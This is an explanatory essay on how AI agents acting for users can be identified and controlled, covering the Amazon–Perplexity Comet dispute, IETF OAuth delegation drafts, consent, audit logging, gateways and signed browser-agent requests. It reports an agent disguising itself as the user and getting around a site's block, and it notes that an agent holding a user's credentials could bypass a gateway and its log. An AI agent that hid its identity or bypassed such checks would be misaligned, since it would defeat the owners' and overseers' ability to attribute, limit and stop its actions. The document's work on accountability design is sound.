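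Amazon's statements give this fear some support. In its public reply to Perplexity, quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Amazon said it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet, which goes well beyond asking for identification. It made the same request about Meta's agent, Muse, and blocked Muse when Meta declined. According to Constantin, an Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision whether to take part, as she said food delivery apps do with restaurants.

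Browser makers faced a milder version of this problem. Educated Guesswork explains that many sites disable features based on the user-agent string, so new browsers include the names of older ones to keep those features. Chrome's string still contains "Mozilla" and "Safari", but it also contains "Chrome", so sites can identify the browser, which they can't do from Comet's string.

Services other than shops also have a motive to exclude automated tools. The Knight Institute told the appeals court that journalists and researchers use such tools to study online platforms, often through accounts that users have volunteered. If every tool had to identify itself, a platform could block the ones whose findings might embarrass it.

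Concealment has not protected agents very well, though. Amazon found and blocked Comet's agent within weeks, and it also blocked Muse, which Amazon says does not identify itself. Each side can keep adjusting its software, but users cannot rely on an agent that might lose access overnight. A rule against unfair exclusion would address the problem more directly, because a shop could see that an agent was present but would need a good reason to refuse it. Without such a rule, a company that agrees to identify its agent takes a commercial risk, so Perplexity's refusal is understandable.

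### Who pays for the agent's disguise

The problems with impersonation depend on how many people and agents are involved. They are relatively small for a customer with one browser agent on her own laptop. She probably remembers which orders she placed herself, and she can stop the agent by closing Comet, without asking Amazon to revoke anything. If the agent buys the wrong kettle, she can probably return it.

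Amazon has less control over an agent that acts as the user. It can't stop the agent for one customer without risking her own access, or slow down agents in general without slowing down people who shop quickly. If a faulty update made thousands of agents order the wrong goods, Amazon would have to use timing and other indirect evidence to work out which orders were affected. Kaba complains that Amazon has already spent money tracing Comet's activity, and had to start again after Perplexity got around the block. Much of this expense falls on the shop, even though the customer gets most of the convenience.

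In Alice's company, the employer pays for both the week spent restoring 38 suppliers and the time spent finding out who deleted them. The arguments about exclusion mostly don't apply to the employer, because it chooses which agents its staff may use and sets the rules of its ledger. Impersonation is a reasonable temporary measure if an important service cannot read composite tokens. Once the service can read them, the employer gains very little by leaving out the agent's name.

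### Privacy against accountability

Identifying an agent also reveals something about its user. If Alice's personal agent gives every site the same unique identifier, sites that compare their records can connect her visits, even where she has not signed in or has used a different name. The identifier would work like a tracking cookie that she could not delete. A name shared by every copy of a product reveals only that she uses that product, though a shop might still use the knowledge that a program is choosing for her.

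Investigators want a name that identifies one agent over a long period. A product name is too vague, and an identifier that changes every day makes it harder to connect a series of small thefts. But the more precisely a name identifies one agent over time, the more useful it also is for building a profile of the user.

The conflict is smaller when the user has signed in. Amazon already knows who she is and what she has bought, so learning that an agent placed one of the orders adds little to what it knows about her. The ledger needs an identifier for the agent that stays the same from one call to the next, but the payroll system and outside websites don't need to recognise it. An authorization server could give the agent a different identifier at each service and keep a private list connecting them. The owner of the ledger could still search the ledger's log, block the agent and count the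 agent's calls.

If one agent caused harm at several services, investigators would need that list, and someone would have to decide when they could see it. Whoever kept the list could also track the user across services, so an employer would be a more suitable keeper than an advertising company.

Hiding the agent from websites does not hide the user's activity from the agent's maker. The Assistant sends screenshots of the pages it works on to Perplexity's servers. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that two users filed a proposed class action in November 2026, alleging that Comet kept collecting the address of every site they visited after they turned that collection off. One of them had used Comet for online banking and to look up medical conditions. Perplexity did not immediately respond to CNA's report, and the claims are unproven.

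## What delegation requires of each party

For an employer's ledger to identify when an agent is acting, the agent has to prove its identity and the user has to approve that particular agent. The authorization server then has to make sure the token names the agent the user approved, and the service has to use that name. Suppose Alice's company has restored the 38 suppliers and wants her to try the clean-up again, this time with a composite token.

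### An identity the agent can prove

Alice cannot approve an agent that the authorization server doesn't recognize, so the agent needs an identity first. In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that has to identify itself to other systems. Companies already have methods for managing workloads, and Kasselman and colleagues apply these to agents. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, which is unique within the organization's systems and stays the same for the life of that identity.

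An agent must be able to prove that the identifier it uses is its own. In the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, a company's platform gathers evidence about the agent when it starts, such as where it is running, how it is configured and whether its software is intact. If the evidence satisfies the company's policy, the platform issues a credential that links the identifier to a secret key. The credential expires quickly, and the platform renews it automatically and can check the agent again each time. Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys an "antipattern" because they work for whoever holds them, carry no identity, usually last a long time and are awkward to replace.

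*Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a workshop paper by Kalyanasundaram from the sign-in vendor WSO2, is more lenient. It accepts a simple shared secret for low-risk agents in controlled environments and recommends stronger proof as the work becomes more sensitive. A shared secret seems sensible for an agent that only summarises documents, but anyone who copied the invoice agent's secret could obtain tokens in its name.

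The stricter method needs a platform that can vouch for the agent. A company may well have one for programs on its own servers, but probably not for an agent Alice installed on her laptop.

### Product, deployment or run

The company also has to decide what the agent's name refers to. It could be the vendor's product, the finance department's deployment of that product (with its own instructions and tools), or a single run, from Alice's instruction to the end of the job. Kasselman and colleagues require a unique, stable identifier for each workload but let the company decide how much one workload covers.

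| The name identifies | Example | What the ledger's owner can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product | `invoice-agent` | Apply one rule to every copy | Cannot tell one department's copy from another's |
| A deployment | `finance/invoice-agent` | Set permissions and quotas for the finance department's copy | Cannot separate two jobs running at once |
| A single run | `finance/invoice-agent/run-4127` | Find every call from one job | Rules and quotas for that name do not apply to the next run |

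It is usually best for the token to name the agent's deployment. If it named the run, Alice would have to approve a new name for every job, and she has to give her approval before the run exists. Naming the product instead would extend her approval to a copy that another department had set up with different tools.

The company can record the run and the model elsewhere. If the authorization server issues a new token for each job, the token's unique identifier can also identify the run. Kalyanasundaram recommends registering each agent with its purpose, its model version and a person or team responsible for its behaviour. An investigator who finds `finance/invoice-agent` in the ledger's log could then look up which model the agent was using and whom to contact, as long as the registry keeps old entries when the vendor changes the model.

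The registry also helps when the company retires an agent. Kalyanasundaram proposes that removing an agent should also remove any sub-agents whose identities derive from it, so that they do not keep their access after everyone has forgotten about them.

### Alice approves a named agent

In the ordinary consent flow, Alice approves an application. That is enough if the invoice agent is itself the application. But if she typed her instructions into a staff chat program that can call on five agents, the consent page would name the chat program, and she would not know which agent was getting access to the ledger.

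*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025), also from WSO2, proposes a remedy that adds two parameters to the ordinary OAuth flow. `requested_actor` names the agent when the application asks for consent, and `actor_token` proves the agent's identity when the application collects the access token. Senarath and Dissanayaka consider token exchange insufficient because it has no step in which the user approves the agent in her browser and does not specify how to get the user's token.

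For Alice's clean-up, the flow would go as follows:

1. The invoice agent tells the chat program that it needs to use the ledger for Alice, and gives its identifier.
2. The chat program tries the ledger, which refuses the request because the token is missing or lacks the necessary permission.
3. The chat program sends Alice's browser to the authorization server. The request contains the usual information plus `requested_actor=finance/invoice-agent`.
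4. The authorization server checks that it knows an agent by that name. Alice signs in, sees the names of the chat program and the agent along with the permissions they want, and approves.
5. The authorization server returns a single-use authorization code, which it has tied to Alice, the chat program and the invoice agent.
6. The chat program sends back the code with an `actor_token`, which the agent obtained earlier by authenticating itself.
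7. The authorization server checks everything and issues an access token with Alice in `sub`, the chat program in `azp` and the invoice agent in `act`.
8. The chat program calls the ledger again with the new token and may pass the result to the agent.

Alice's consent page is the weakest part of this. The draft's introduction promises explicit consent, but its detailed rules state only that the authorization server "MAY display a consent screen" and that the screen "SHOULD" identify the agent. A server could follow the draft without showing Alice the agent's name. Her employer might reasonably approve some agents for everyone in advance, but the token would then be evidence of the employer's decision rather than Alice's.

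The draft's sample token calls the agent `actor-finance-v1`, which looks like a deployment name with a version number. If the authorization server treats each version as a new agent, Alice has to approve it again after every upgrade. A cautious company might want a new approval when the vendor changes the model, but it would be tiresome for weekly bug fixes.

Kasselman and colleagues make the agent the OAuth client, so they do not need `requested_actor`. The consent page can name the agent as the application asking for access. The agent proves its identity directly to the authorization server when it redeems the code, and its name goes in `client_id`. This is simpler for an agent with its own registration, but it doesn't help Alice choose among five agents inside one chat program.

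Consent at the start of a task may not be enough for a risky action later. Many agents pause and display a question such as "Delete these suppliers?" in their own window. Kasselman and colleagues do not accept a click there as authorization. They say the agent should instead ask the authorization server to get Alice's approval, for example through a notification on her phone, so that she answers the server rather than the agent. They suggest an existing OpenID protocol, but acknowledge that it may need more design work to handle approvals mid-task.

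### The authorization server matches the agent to the consent

When the chat program redeems the code, the authorization server compares the subject of the `actor_token` with the agent Alice approved, which the server stored with the code. If the two differ, Senarath and Dissanayaka require the server to refuse the request.

Without this comparison, the chat program could show Alice the invoice agent on the consent page and then obtain a token for a travel agent she had never heard of. The check also makes a stolen code less useful, because the thief would also need the invoice agent's token.

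The check does not prove that the agent makes the later calls. In the draft's flow, the chat program sends the agent's token to the authorization server and uses the resulting access token at the ledger. (In one passage the server issues the access token to the client, and in another to the actor.) Since the access token is a bearer token, the chat program could use it for a call that the agent never chose, and `act` would still name the invoice agent. This may not matter much if one company runs both programs, but if different companies run them, the invoice agent's developer has good reason to object.

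Under McGuinness's draft, if the authorization server binds a delegated token to a secret key, the key must belong to the party that `act` identifies as the current actor. This would reduce the problem because the chat program could not use the token without the invoice agent's key. But the draft leaves binding optional, so a company has to ask for it.

### The ledger reads the name, applies its rules and logs the call

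The ledger now has a token that names Alice, the chat program and the invoice agent. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* is mostly about making sure that the ledger and the authorization server interpret such a token in the same way. Under his rules, it might look like this, leaving out the time and identifier claims:

```
{
  "iss": "login.example.com",
  "sub": "alice",
  "azp": "staff-chat",
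  "aud": "ledger-service",
  "scope": "suppliers.read suppliers.write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "finance/invoice-agent",
    "iss": "login.example.com",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
  }
}
```

The token exchange standard makes the issuer inside `act` optional, but McGuinness always requires it because two companies could each have an agent named `finance/invoice-agent`. The inner `iss` identifies whose naming system the agent's name comes from, which may not be that of the organization that issued the token. If `sub_profile` is missing, a ledger with different rules for different kinds of actor must treat the agent as unclassified and should apply its stricter rules.

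The draft also tries to remove several inconsistencies between systems:

- **Token types.** An agent's work may involve an access token, a signed grant that it takes to another company's authorization server, and a short-lived token that a service passes between its own internal components. Separate specifications define these, with different conventions. McGuinness uses the same `act` structure in all three.
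- **Missing actors.** An authorization server that receives a token with an `act` claim may not drop the claim when it issues a replacement. If it can't preserve the actor's name, it has to refuse the request.
- **False delegation.** A server may not add an `act` claim merely because `sub` and `client_id` differ.
- **Advertised support.** A service can publish a setting, `actor_profile_required`, to announce that delegated requests must name the actor in this format. An authorization server can publish the kinds of actor it supports, so an agent can find out before it asks for a token that the server only handles ordinary services.

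A ledger that requires delegation for some requests must not accept a composite token and then treat the request as if Alice had made it herself, as software that reads only `sub` would. McGuinness's draft leaves the authorization rules to the ledger's owner, including whether a finance agent may delete suppliers.

It does specify how the ledger should refuse. Suppose the owner has banned agents from deleting, and the invoice agent tries it anyway. If the ledger returned `insufficient_scope`, a program that followed Senarath and Dissanayaka's flow would send Alice back to the consent page to approve more access. Even if she approved everything, the next attempt would fail, because the ban applies to agents whatever their scope. McGuinness therefore adds a separate error, `actor_unauthorized`, so that the agent does not keep asking her for more access.

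The ledger should log the refusal too. Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum for what each audit record has to contain: the authenticated agent, the user it acts for (if any), the resource, the requested action and the decision, the time, a number for matching the record with others, any assessment of risk that affected the decision, and any revocation and its cause. The logs must also reveal tampering. For the agent's second attempt, part of the entry might read:

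```
14:06:31  agent=finance/invoice-agent  user=alice  action=suppliers.delete
          records=38  decision=refused  reason=actor_unauthorized  request=r-7741
```

The entry should identify the token by its identifier or a hash, and not contain the token itself.

A company with older tokens can switch gradually. McGuinness suggests that authorization servers first issue tokens with both `client_id` and `act`, while services record any mismatches between the two. Once the company understands the mismatches, a service can start refusing delegated requests that have no `act` claim.

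However, a service can refuse delegated requests only if it can distinguish them from users' own requests. `actor_profile_required` does not apply to tokens that users present for themselves, and an agent using Alice's session looks exactly like Alice. The company therefore also has to keep agents away from its employees' own credentials, for instance by running the agents in a sandbox without those credentials.

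Chains of agents need more than this, because relying on nested `act` claims means trusting whoever issued the last token. *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that each agent in a chain sign its own step.

### How far the proposals have got

Anyone may submit an IETF draft, which lasts at most six months unless its authors update it. Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft expired on 27 February 2026, and no working group had adopted it. McGuinness published his on 30 April 2026, also as an individual submission, with an expiry date of 1 November.

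The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has got further. The IETF's working group on workload identity (WIMSE) has adopted it, and in September 2026 the IETF listed it as replaced by a group document called `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. "Aims" presumably stands for "Agent Identity Management System", the draft's term for everything needed to identify agents and control their access. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text. It is not yet a standard, and the group may still change any of it.

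The July 2026 version of the adopted draft still puts the agent's name in the `client_id` claim, while McGuinness's proposal puts it in `act`. One token can carry both claims, but a developer who follows only the adopted draft could produce a token without `act`, which a ledger that follows McGuinness's rules would not treat as delegated.

The IETF's OAuth group could settle the matter. Its new charter, *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), includes new mechanisms for authorizing automated agents that work for users, including agents that operate across several organizations. The charter sets dated milestones for other documents, such as OAuth 2.1, but gives no date for these mechanisms.

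McGuinness's draft standardises how a token describes the actor, but it does not give services a way to advertise how an application selects an agent during the consent flow. `requested_actor` served that purpose, and nothing seems to have replaced it. Until someone revives it or provides an alternative, each vendor has to devise its own way for Alice to approve one of the five agents in her chat program.

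Companies will not wait for all this, and South warns that vendors may build proprietary identity systems for agents. Developers would then have to repeat integration work, and customers would be left with several security models, each with its own weaknesses. The WIMSE draft has six authors, who work for AWS, Okta, Ping Identity, OpenAI, Zscaler and Defakto Security, so at least some large vendors want a common approach. Their products may still issue tokens that don't follow the draft. A buyer should ask for a decoded sample token and check which claim contains the agent's name, whether that name refers to a product or a deployment, and what happens to the name when a tool server exchanges the token.

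### Putting a gateway in front of an old service

If the ledger's software is too old to read an `act` claim, the usual compromise is to put a gateway in front of it. Kalyanasundaram describes such a gateway between an agent and a tool server. The gateway authenticates the agent, decides which tools it may use, checks both the agent's identity and the user's permissions, and logs every call with its parameters and result. With the old ledger, the gateway must also sign in as Alice.

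The agent sends the gateway a composite token intended for the gateway. The gateway checks the token, applies the company's rules for agents and records both names. It then exchanges the token for a credential that the ledger accepts, or uses one it already holds for Alice, and forwards the request. Kasselman and colleagues allow this kind of exchange for older systems that can't accept an agent's normal credential, although in their version the agent makes the exchange itself. Having the gateway make the exchange is safer because the agent never holds a credential that would let it reach the ledger directly as Alice.

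If the company had used a gateway on the day of the original deletion, without a ban on deletions by agents, the two logs might have read:

```
Gateway
  14:06:31  user=alice  agent=finance/invoice-agent  token=token-88
            action=suppliers.delete  records=38  decision=allowed
            request=r-2206  outgoing=session-63

Old ledger
  14:06:31  user=alice  credential=session-63
            action=suppliers.delete  records=38
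```

Records made beyond the gateway's outgoing connection don't identify the agent. An investigator can still trace the deletion to the agent by looking up `session-63` in the gateway's log, but only if the gateway opened that session for this agent and this user alone. If all of Alice's agents share a session, the investigator has to match the entries by time and action. If the gateway used the session from Alice's own browser, her clicks would be mixed in too.

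The gap also affects anything the ledger does afterwards. Suppose an overnight job cancels all payments to deleted suppliers and sends the bank the name of whoever deleted them. The bank's log will show Alice's name. To find the agent, someone would have to trace the deletion from the bank's log to the ledger's and then to the gateway's, and all three logs would still have to exist.

The compromise preserves more control than someone reading the ledger's log would expect. The gateway can refuse deletions, give the agent its own quota and close `session-63` without signing Alice out. For the employer, this may be nearly as good as a new ledger. It is less useful to an outside company hosting the ledger, whose staff will see only Alice in the ledger's log unless the employer shares the gateway's log.

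The gateway also becomes an attractive target. If it stores credentials for 300 employees, a thief who breaks in can act as any of them, and the log will attribute the thief's actions to those employees. Short-lived credentials, issued only when an agent needs them, would limit the damage. The company must also stop agents from using employees' credentials directly. An agent that can still find Alice's key on her laptop can bypass the gateway, its rules and its log.

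### What browser agents can offer

A browser agent that works in Alice's logged-in session needs neither a composite token nor a gateway. South argues that the open web will be locked down unless websites can reliably authenticate such agents.

The signed requests of Web Bot Auth supply part of what delegation requires. The agent's platform must keep a secret signing key and publish the matching public key, and the website must check the signatures. The user takes no part in these steps, so the signature is not evidence that she gave permission.

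Kasselman and colleagues describe a similar scheme for agents that call services directly, in which the signature has to cover the method (whether the request reads, changes or deletes something), the path and the content. They note that signing the path alone protects neither the method nor the name of the site. Someone who intercepted a request signed this way might be able to change it from reading a supplier's record to deleting the record.

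A website could supply the missing permission itself. A shop might add a page to each customer's account where she can allow a named platform to place orders of up to $50. Each order would come with her cookie and the platform's signature, and the shop could check it against the shop's own record of what she had allowed. That would amount to delegation to a product. The shop could not distinguish two agents that she ran on the same platform, but it could block the platform for her alone or ask her to confirm larger orders.

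The shop would need to confirm any change to that permission with her on another device, because an agent working in her session could open the same account page and raise the limit to $5,000. The signature is also voluntary, so an agent whose maker leaves it out will still look like the customer.
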